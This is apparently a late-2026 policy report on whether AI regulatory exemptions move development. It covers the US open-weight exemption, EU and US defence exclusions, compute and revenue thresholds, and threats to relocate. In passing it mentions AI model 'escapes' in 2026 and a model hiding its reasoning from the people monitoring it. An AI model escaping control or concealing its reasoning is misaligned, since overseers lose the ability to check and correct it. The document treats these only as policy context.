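If the exemption caused migration, we would expect developers that had planned closed models to have published their weights instead. American companies that already published weights might also have grown at the expense of those with closed models.

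Before August 2026, the strongest open models were already Chinese. According to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on one leaderboard for website coding, a narrow skill. Nvidia was a leading American developer of open models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed.

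In October another Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.3, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported. As of early December, the best open models are still Chinese, and no leading American developer is known to have openly released its best model in response to the exemption. But four months is a short test, because companies had probably planned most of the autumn's releases before August. A response might not appear until 2027.

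A developer that makes its money by selling access to its models has little reason to switch to open release. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year from access. If a review delayed its new model by 30 days, it would lose about $800 million if it sold nothing in that time, but the real loss would be much smaller because customers could keep paying for the old model. If it published the new model's weights instead, any cloud provider could sell access to the model without paying the developer, and most of the $10 billion might disappear.

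The exemption could matter more to companies that earn their money from something other than models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, and Meta sells advertising, so either can give a model away to weaken a rival that charges for one. But both were publishing models years before the framework existed, and the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) had already promised to encourage open models.

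Open developers may have helped bring about the exemption. Nvidia and the other signatories published their letter on 24 July, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet members the following week, according to Mitchell. The government presented the exemption a few days later. The timing is a reason not to assume that the size of the open sector is a result of the exemption, although it does not prove that the lobbying worked.

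Chinese developers were not subject to American review. The framework relies on companies that want the government's favor, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that it was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese companies have other reasons to publish weights. Foreign customers who would not send data to China can run the models on their own machines, and a free model puts pressure on American rivals' prices.

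Customers could switch to exempt open models even if developers don't change their plans. Banks and retailers like open models because they can control the cost and keep their data in-house, PYMNTS notes. Anthropic's sudden shutdown in June gave them another reason, since no one else can switch off a model they have downloaded. If some of them switched because of it, use of exempt models would have grown. Vagle says open models are surging in popularity, but he cites a report from the spring, so the growth began before the shutdown.

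The export controls that China proposed on 16 October for 23 AI technologies may soon provide a better test. The draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempts access through an application programming interface (API), the usual way of selling a closed model, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the restricted technologies include ways of finding software vulnerabilities.

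If the final rule treats publishing weights as overseas deployment, Chinese developers will have a reason to keep some models closed. Researchers could check whether models with strong hacking abilities stay closed while others remain open. A general move towards closed models would be weaker evidence of the rule's effect, because Chinese companies may also want to start charging for their best work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) says the draft is part of the commerce ministry's routine work and is not aimed at any country.

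### The dispute over reviewing open models

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the American exemption in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that users will modify an open model in thousands of ways, so a government test of the original could be out of date within days and give false confidence. He also expects reviews to favour large companies, which can absorb the costs, and to help China by making American open models slower and more expensive to release. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the signatories of the July letter made a similar argument about China.

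Oktenli is right that a test of the original model will miss some of what modified versions can do. But testers could also modify the model, by removing its safeguards and connecting it to hacking tools, and then measure the worst it can do. The result would not cover every later version, but it would be more informative than no test, and the government has no other chance to act before the weights are public.

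The burden on small developers depends on which models the government reviews. A review limited to state-of-the-art models would exempt most of them, and Axios expects it would also exempt closed companies with less advanced systems. A developer releasing a frontier model openly could be delayed by up to 30 days. That might matter in a close race with a Chinese rival, though the government could help by running the tests while the developer prepares its release.

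Critics of the exemption worry about China too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser and one of Yew's co-authors, told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a boost. The exemption for American open models can't help those companies directly, because Chinese models avoid the review either way. Chinese companies could gain from the review of American closed models, because it delays their American competitors. Reviewing American open models as well would delay more of those competitors, so the exemption's defenders have the better argument on this narrow point.

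The US government has also considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they host Chinese open models, and putting the models' developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. By mid-October it had not listed any of these developers for copying American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

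The strongest argument against the exemption is that open releases are the hardest to undo. The framework's request for testing applies to developers that can withdraw their models but not to those that can't. Oktenli correctly replies that the escapes of 2026 involved closed models, but those were also the most capable models, so the incidents are little evidence of what an equally capable open model would do after a user removed its safeguards.

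### How much risk the exemption adds now

The best open models still trail the best closed ones by some months. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (March 2026 or earlier) put the difference in performance at about 15%, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the gap as closing rapidly. In August 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett) still called open models less advanced than the top American ones.

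While that gap lasts, the exemption probably adds little risk, because most of the danger from open models would exist without it. The most capable open models are Chinese, and their developers would not have volunteered for American tests. American open models are weaker, so few or none would have met a state-of-the-art standard.

Testing closed models also gives the government advance notice about open ones. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecoms agency, has called closed models good indicators of what open ones may be able to do. If open models are six months behind, one with the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would be available to download around October. Governments and companies would have until then to repair the software it could attack. If the gap were one month, they would barely have time to find the flaws.

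An open model can also trail the best closed models overall but lead in one area, as Kimi K3 did in website coding. If a future open model took the lead in hacking or biology, there would be no advance warning of that ability from closed models.

The White House's reported plan to include open models once they reach the frontier would bring American policy closer to the EU's. But officials would need to test an open model to know whether it had reached the frontier, and benchmark results published after release come too late to keep the weights private. Officials could give every large American open model a short screening and fully review only the few that did well. *Beyond the Binary* argues for tiered release, in which access depends on a model's risks. This would leave time to screen a model before anyone could download its weights.

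## Defence and national security exclusions

Most civilian AI laws do not apply to what armed forces and intelligence agencies do with the models they buy. The US Department of Defense buys American frontier models, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, administers the classified benchmarks for them. The department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July.

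Developers might migrate civilian work into defence programmes to escape civilian rules. Armed forces might also adopt models that companies built for civilian customers, but they would have good reason to do that with or without an exemption.

### Where the AI Act draws the line

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone supplies or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that the exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who uses it. The table combines the guidelines with recital 24 of the Act, using the Council of the European Union's text.

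| Case | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only to armed forces | No |
| A company offers one face-recognition system to both police and intelligence agencies | Yes, and the company must make it comply |
| An army adopts a civilian product | Not to the army's use, though civilian sales stay covered |
| A police force borrows a military system, even briefly | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |
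| A private contractor identifies people in a crowd for an intelligence agency | No |
| Europol or Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, uses a system | Yes |

A supplier that offers a system for even one civilian purpose falls under the EU AI Act. The defence and national security exclusion mentions only systems, whereas the one for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU presumably still has duties for that model even if an army is among its customers.

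It is harder to separate national security, which the exclusion covers, from public security, which it does not. The EU's Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state, for example against terrorism. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the court has defined public security in similar terms. But a threat to national security must be severe and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. A developer can't apply that test when it puts a system on the market, because it doesn't know what threats its customers will face.

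### Whether the EU had to leave defence out

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on the power to regulate the internal market, while a few of its rules on policing rest on the power to protect personal data. Neither power is an obvious basis for regulating military operations.

That explains the exclusion, but it doesn't show that it had to be so wide. The EU already uses its market powers to regulate how governments buy defence equipment. Vogiatzoglou goes further, arguing that the exclusion conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net*, the telecoms case. In her reading, national security takes an activity outside EU law only when the state acts without private companies. If the court agreed, contractors could lose the exclusion while the agencies they work for kept it.

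One weakness in her argument is that the ruling concerned EU law that already applied and did not oblige the EU to regulate everything it has the power to regulate.

### A treaty and a presidential memorandum

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, treats security and defence differently in its convention on AI. A country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely, without any such condition. The European Commission (2025) attributes the defence exclusion to the organisation's founding statute, which keeps it out of defence matters.

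*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the national security provision a "blanket exemption". That is a little harsh, because the exemption has a condition attached, but the negotiators did widen it. Constantino and van der Linden note that a December 2023 draft exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests, and that the final text omits "essential".

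The convention probably hasn't moved any work so far. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026.

The United States has no general AI law from which to exclude defence. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, reports that federal rules for defence and intelligence are separate from civilian ones and that different agencies have their own frameworks. The best known is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use, and requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. In October 2024 the Biden administration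 added a framework that banned some national security uses of AI and required risk assessments for others.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memorandum also directs the FBI and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. The memorandum orders an update of the autonomous weapons directive and bars companies from disabling models the government has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin,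 2026).

The rule against suppliers disabling their models removes one of the safety advantages of closed models. If a supplier discovered a dangerous flaw, the government, not the supplier, would decide whether military users kept the model. The government has a fair reason for the rule, since a supplier that could shut down software during a battle would have power over the operation. But officials would have to understand the flaw well enough to act on the supplier's warning.

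### Twenty jurisdictions, with defence left out

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules in the EU and 19 other places that host no frontier developer, such as Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It reports that defence exclusions comparable to the EU's recur across the sample, but it doesn't count them. The study left out defence and national security rules themselves, because governments often don't publish them and a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist.

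Their findings on civilian rules help show where an exclusion could matter. Only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. A developer in most of these places would gain little by moving into defence work, because it has few civilian duties to escape. The incentive to move should be strongest in the EU, and perhaps in South Korea, which has binding duties to assess risks.

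### Escaping into defence work

The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, is a natural place to look for developers taking civilian work into defence. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) describes two of its projects. FaRADAI, an €18 million project that includes the German company Hensoldt, develops AI for military settings where data is scarce. EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project led by the Spanish company Indra, automates the response to cyber incidents on military networks.

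Both companies also develop technology for civilian use. Indra's IndraMind is meant for both defence operations and civil infrastructure, and Hensoldt makes computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft. Hensoldt says nobody has used these computers or sensors for civilian purposes. Besliu reports that neither company has explained what stops data and tools from passing between its military and civilian work.

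The two projects do not show that anyone moved into defence work to avoid civilian rules. Hensoldt and Indra were defence contractors long before the AI Act, and the fund pays only for defence research. The critics Besliu interviewed mostly worry about the reverse, that AI from military programmes will move into policing and other civilian uses. The Act applies once that happens, but Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that by then it may be too late to check how the developer collected its data. No EU institution tracks what happens to the fund's AI systems after a project ends.

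A military project gives a developer little extra freedom before release, because the Act's research exemption already covers most civilian development at that stage. Military and civilian projects differ mainly when the system is sold. A developer that trained a system on classified data may be unable to document that data for a civilian regulator, which could make it harder to enter the civilian market later.

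Vogiatzoglou doubts that companies would profit from building systems only for national security to avoid the Act. Suppose a company expects €5 million in sales to police forces and €3 million to armed forces. If it abandoned the police market, it would lose €5 million in sales to save perhaps €400,000 in compliance costs, the upper estimate that Yew and colleagues cite. It could build a separate version for armed forces, but the police version would still have to comply.

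A company cannot make a system that the Act bans legal by spending money on compliance. For example, the Act prohibits building a face-recognition database by scraping photographs from the internet without a specific target. National security agencies might be the only lawful customers in the EU for a company that does this, though data protection law could still be an obstacle. The exclusion is most likely to attract work on banned systems, but there is no public record of a company changing its business for this reason.

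Governments could also relabel other uses of AI as national security. Constantino and van der Linden note that the term sometimes extends even to police intelligence units. A ministry that wanted to use a banned system on demonstrators might describe them as a threat to the state. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent for governments invoking national security too broadly. The scandal shows that officials are willing to stretch the term, but it predates the AI Act.

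Police and border agencies may have less need to relabel their work as national security, because they obtained exceptions within the Act. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* lists an exemption until 2030 for the EU's large policing and migration databases, and secrecy over the testing and use of security systems. An informal group of senior police officers lobbied for changes to the law and later took credit for several. Statewatch, which campaigns against such systems, writes that its report contains "no smoking guns". The report describes agencies building AI that the Act openly permits, which suggests that they have not needed the national security label.

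Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those for policing and border control, now start in December 2027. Until then, a developer has little reason to move into defence to avoid the Act, unless the Act already bans its system.

### Armed forces and civilian models

The clearest movement of AI capability development is from civilian companies to armed forces. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone footage with AI. Google supplied some of the technology but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of employees objected. Other contractors continued the work. The data company Palantir now makes the main software, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets.

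Anthropic's terms did not allow the military to use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Department of Defense wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Besliu describes the company as resisting pressure to remove these safeguards. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

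The Pentagon held that the law already limits what it may do and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. That is a reasonable view of who should decide. But no statute clearly forbids fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them, so Anthropic's contract was stricter than any law on that subject.

The war on Iran began the day after Trump's order. Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system was reportedly still running Claude. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That pace may still have allowed serious human review, since many officers can work at once and may have examined some targets months earlier, but outsiders cannot check how long they spent on each.

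One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

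It is therefore unknown whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude processed any information about it, and what the officers who approved the strike saw. Palantir's denial could be accurate even if AI contributed, because the software may have correctly displayed an old record that described the building as military. The fault would then lie in the record and with whoever failed to check it. Palantir and the officials who spoke to the press all have an obvious interest in the answer.

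None of this shows that a legal exclusion moved development. The Pentagon wanted Claude because it was among the best models available, and commercial companies make the best models. The United States had no civilian law on frontier models that anyone could avoid through military use, and the EU's Act would not bind American forces in Iran even without Article 2(3). The case is better evidence of a gap in public oversight, because a model that Anthropic developed mainly for civilian customers was reportedly part of a system for choosing targets, and the public has no way to learn how well anyone had tested it for that use.

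### The controls that defence already has

Defenders of the exclusions reply that armed forces have their own rules. The law firm CMS lists the laws of war, export controls and procurement law, which shapes duties to test a system and rights to audit it. Emanuele Gambula of the research group Lexify told Besliu that the procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems are "de facto mandatory". A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires many countries to review whether the use of each new weapon would be lawful. The United States never joined that treaty but carries out similar reviews.

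These controls are in some ways stricter than the AI Act. An army has strong reasons to reject a system that fails in battle, and can test systems on secret data that civilian regulators would never see. But the controls serve other purposes. A weapons review assesses whether soldiers can use a weapon lawfully, and has little to do with whether a model hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it. The American directive covers weapons, so software that only recommends targets to a human is arguably outside it, even if the human almost always agrees.

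Congress and national parliaments can question officials in private and refuse to fund a programme. Their committees could learn what happened in Minab before the public does. But committee members depend heavily on what the armed forces choose to show them, and they usually cannot share classified findings with researchers who might spot a mistake.

Cheverton argues that civilian rules shape defence AI despite the exclusions. Rules for general-purpose models change what companies offer to every customer, including armies. Courts may interpret civilian laws in ways that affect defence work outside combat, and rules on data or copyright can make military systems more expensive to develop. PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence agencies, sponsored her paper, and she presents these effects mainly as harmful to national security.

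The same effects could also be a benefit, because an army that buys a model its developer has already tested for the European market gets some of the safety work that the exclusion did not require. The army benefits only while the military version resembles the civilian one. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. These models refuse less often when working with classified material. A developer can keep the civilian model's abilities and change its safeguards, so testing the civilian version may reveal little about how the military version behaves.

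### What secrecy hides

Nobody outside government can tell how many AI projects armed forces and intelligence agencies run, how much computing power those projects use or how many began as civilian work. Accidents are just as hard to count, because the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not cover excluded systems. The results of weapons reviews are usually secret as well. Without these figures, researchers can't estimate a leakage rate for defence or say whether excluded work is more dangerous than covered work. A lack of known cases is also weaker evidence here than for open models, whose developers publish what they make.

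Researchers could look for indirect evidence of the exclusion's effect, because listed companies often report their defence sales separately and governments publish many contract notices. They could compare European companies whose products become high-risk under the Act in December 2027 with similar companies whose products do not, and see whether the first group shifts towards defence customers. Defence sales will probably rise in both groups, because European governments are spending much more on defence in response to the war in Ukraine. Only a larger rise among companies facing the new duties would suggest that the exclusion had an effect, and even then those companies might have moved towards defence because their products suited what armies were buying.

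## Size thresholds, favoured firms and threats to relocate

Unlike the defence exclusion, size exemptions depend on numbers a developer can forecast, such as the computing power a training run will use or the company's future revenue. This makes a size threshold easy to apply, but it also means a developer knows exactly where to stop to remain exempt.

### The thresholds in late 2026

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
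|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Company revenue | No test | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Universities | Covered unless a research exemption applies | Covered | Exempt for academic research |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

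Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so staying under the threshold does not guarantee an exemption.

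The EU's 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. The threshold was unchanged in September, when Slaughter and May warned in *The EU AI Act* (2026) that the Commission might face more models than it could handle.

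The EU's limit for modified models is more permissive, at a third of the original training compute, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes changes above it as exceptional. For example, a company could use 9 × 10²⁴ operations to make a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations better at hacking and stay below the limit, although that change alone would nearly reach the EU's compute threshold for a new model.

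The Act also gives developers until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A developer could gain two years by releasing a model just before the cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so neither seems to have hurried to beat the cutoff. This is weak evidence, because the Commission could not impose fines for another year. The Commission also treats later versions built on the same large training run as one model, so some new releases may keep the 2027 deadline anyway.

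California's SB 53 sets two size thresholds, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning, must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers lightened the duties of smaller developers late in the process and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

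The plan must cover risks from models the company uses only internally, and the company must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. A large developer therefore cannot avoid this duty by keeping a model off the market, though it perhaps can under the EU's Act.

Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's research is. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, it would have only the basic duties. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that earned $450 million in 2026 could earn $5 billion in 2027 and still avoid the heavier duties until January 2028.

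California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change these definitions, but only legislators can change them. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed going further, with mandatory outside oversight, safety standards, emergency powers to shut AI down and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

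New York's RAISE Act originally extended to distilled models, which are trained to imitate more powerful ones. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments removed that provision, along with tests based on computing cost, and adopted California's thresholds. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 through a portal that opened in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

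The RAISE Act exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research and Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. These exemptions are unlikely to attract much frontier work. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 3,300 of Nvidia's B200 chips a little over six months and cost about $60 million if each chip rented for $4 an hour. A company could in theory pay for such a run at a university, but the run would have to pass as academic research. SB 53 also has no similar exemption.

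### Looking for models just below the line

If developers hold back to avoid a threshold, unusually many models should fall just below it and unusually few just above. Economists call this pattern bunching. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used it in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) to study French labour laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees. A firm that reaches that size must, for example, set up a works council and follow stricter rules on collective redundancies.

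The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In French data from 1995 to 2007, firms clustered just below 50 employees and their number dropped sharply at 50. Garicano and colleagues used this pattern to estimate that the rules that apply from 50 employees cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

Some of those firms may have been larger than they reported. Philippe Askenazy and colleagues (2022) compared the firms' own figures with payroll records, which showed a much smaller drop at 50. Many firms had apparently under-reported their staff, which accounted for part of the cluster. AI developers could do the same with training compute. If a run used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, including 0.2 × 10²⁶ on failed attempts, a developer could leave out those attempts and report 0.9 × 10²⁶ without training a smaller model.

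Some developers of open models publish enough information to estimate the models' training compute. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. The table applies this formula to six well-known models, using the developers' figures.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
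| Kimi K2 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 18 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Open models are a good test of whether developers avoid the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, because those that cross it also lose their documentation exemption. Five of the six are below the threshold, but none is within 20% of it, and their developers could have gone much closer without crossing it. The four Chinese models may be small because their developers were short of chips. Meta released its 70-billion-parameter model alongside one that used nearly four times the threshold amount of compute, so it was evidently not trying to stay below the threshold.

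No cluster appears, but six models are too few to rule one out. All six came out after EU legislators agreed on the threshold in December 2023 but before the duties began in August 2025. A developer might respond differently now that the duties apply.

The test is even harder at 10²⁶ operations. Most of the largest models are closed, and outside estimates of their training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶, so a cluster just below the threshold would be hard to detect. Training compute also grows so quickly that few models fall just below the threshold. A developer whose largest run grows fourfold each year goes from half the threshold to the threshold in six months, and may release only one model in that time.

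The threshold does not seem to have kept the leading developers below it. Maldonado notes that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Brookings has nevertheless raised the worry that companies will stay just under one of SB 53's thresholds. This is more plausible for compute than for revenue, because holding revenue below $500 million to avoid writing a safety plan would be expensive.

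The EU's AI Office could run a better test than outsiders can. PPC Land reports that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. Those notifications don't cover models that stop just below it, but developers of smaller closed models must record their training compute and give it to the office on request. The office could request those figures and check for gaps.

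### Why training compute is a weaker marker now

Compute thresholds made most sense when developers improved models mainly by training them with more computing power. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, weakens the link between training compute and ability. According to Slaughter and May, the EU's guidelines do not count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. If a developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and then a student with 4 × 10²⁴, the student may have many of the teacher's abilities but is below both the European and the American thresholds.

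The teacher model's developer would still be covered because of that larger model. The gap in coverage is bigger when another company trains the student model. If that company has no large model of its own, it may have none of these duties, even though its product is nearly as capable as a covered one.

Developers can also improve answers by letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it, as OpenAI did with o1, released in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the much smaller o3-mini soon matched the full o1 in mathematics and coding, though its training had probably used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company could also run hundreds of small models together on one task. None of this computing counts towards a training threshold.

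Training compute still has some use despite these developments. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, argue that with the same effort per answer, a model with more training tends to do better than one with less. They also consider training compute hard to manipulate, because most models are far enough from the threshold that disputes about what to count would not matter. They accept that distillation is a serious obstacle, and recommend using compute to select models and then testing what those models can do.

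None of this shows that developers adopted these techniques to avoid the law. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and computing for longer gives better results, so developers would have used both methods even if the law had no threshold.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a threshold based on the company. In their example, a developer would be covered if it spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. A company that met the threshold could not avoid coverage by dividing its work among small models. A rich laboratory with no revenue would also be covered if it spent that much.

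The stronger argument for company-level rules is that some risks do not come from any one model. A thief might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the software that monitors internal systems. One model may be a skilled autonomous agent that knows little biology, while a weaker model in the same company has been trained on dangerous biological data. Testing each separately could miss what they can do together. Company-level rules also avoid arguments about when an updated model counts as new, because the company can report important changes at regular intervals, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

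A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious.

Relabelling the spending may be easier. Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021) used Chinese tax records to study tax cuts for companies whose R&D passed a certain level, and estimated that about 24% of the R&D these companies reported was really other expenses. An AI developer would instead want to appear below the threshold, and might report some of its research as customer support.

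Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a more serious weakness, that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. A small company that cheaply distils a powerful model would fall below both a $1 billion spending threshold and a compute threshold. Testing every model for dangerous abilities would catch it, but a law that applied only after a developer found such abilities would give developers a reason not to test for them.

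SB 53 is already a compromise between regulating models and regulating companies. It applies to developers based on the compute used to train a model, but several of its duties concern how the whole company manages risk. In 2025, Weil and colleagues still preferred compute to company size as the main test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based approach has become more persuasive as companies get more out of small models and internal research, but it would need another rule for capable companies that spend little.

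### Relief for named companies

Governments sometimes give relief to particular companies through licences or contracts. This can directly affect location, because a licence may specify where the goods go. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had obtained American licences to send the United Arab Emirates Nvidia chips equivalent to about 60,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. It could not have legally sent them there without the licences. But Microsoft said it was using its chips in the country to give customers access to models from several developers, so this is evidence only that computing moved, and doesn't show that the development of new models did.

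Exemptions can also keep work where it already is. In 2023 the United States let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American chipmaking tools into their Chinese factories without a separate licence each time. Both companies had built those factories before the controls began, so the permission did not cause the original investment, though it may have prevented a move out of China. Empire AI is a similar case, since New York announced the consortium before the RAISE Act existed.

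The US government's agreements with named AI developers are harder to classify. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The agreements add scrutiny, unless signing helps a company avoid stricter oversight. There is no public sign that they affected where anyone trains models.

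The export order of June 2026 did the reverse and burdened a named company, Anthropic. Its rivals could keep selling their models during the 19 days the order lasted. Some customers probably switched to them, but 19 days is too short to move a research programme.

The exemption for US-headquartered companies in the November 2026 chip rule may eventually provide better evidence, because it favours a whole group of companies in five named countries.

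### Threats to leave

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The next month, more than 150 European business leaders warned in an open letter that the rules could lead innovative companies to move abroad.

In late 2022, appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI, and several European AI associations ran the best-known survey on the question, covering 113 start-ups and 15 venture capital firms. Eighteen of the start-ups, about 16%, said they were considering either stopping AI development or moving outside the EU. Because the figure combines the two answers, it does not show how many were considering relocation.

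The survey took place while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act. At least a third of the start-ups expected their systems to count as high-risk, whereas the Commission had estimated 5–15% of AI systems. If the Commission's estimate was closer, many of the start-ups were reacting to duties they would never have. The survey's prediction has not been properly tested, because most of the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect.

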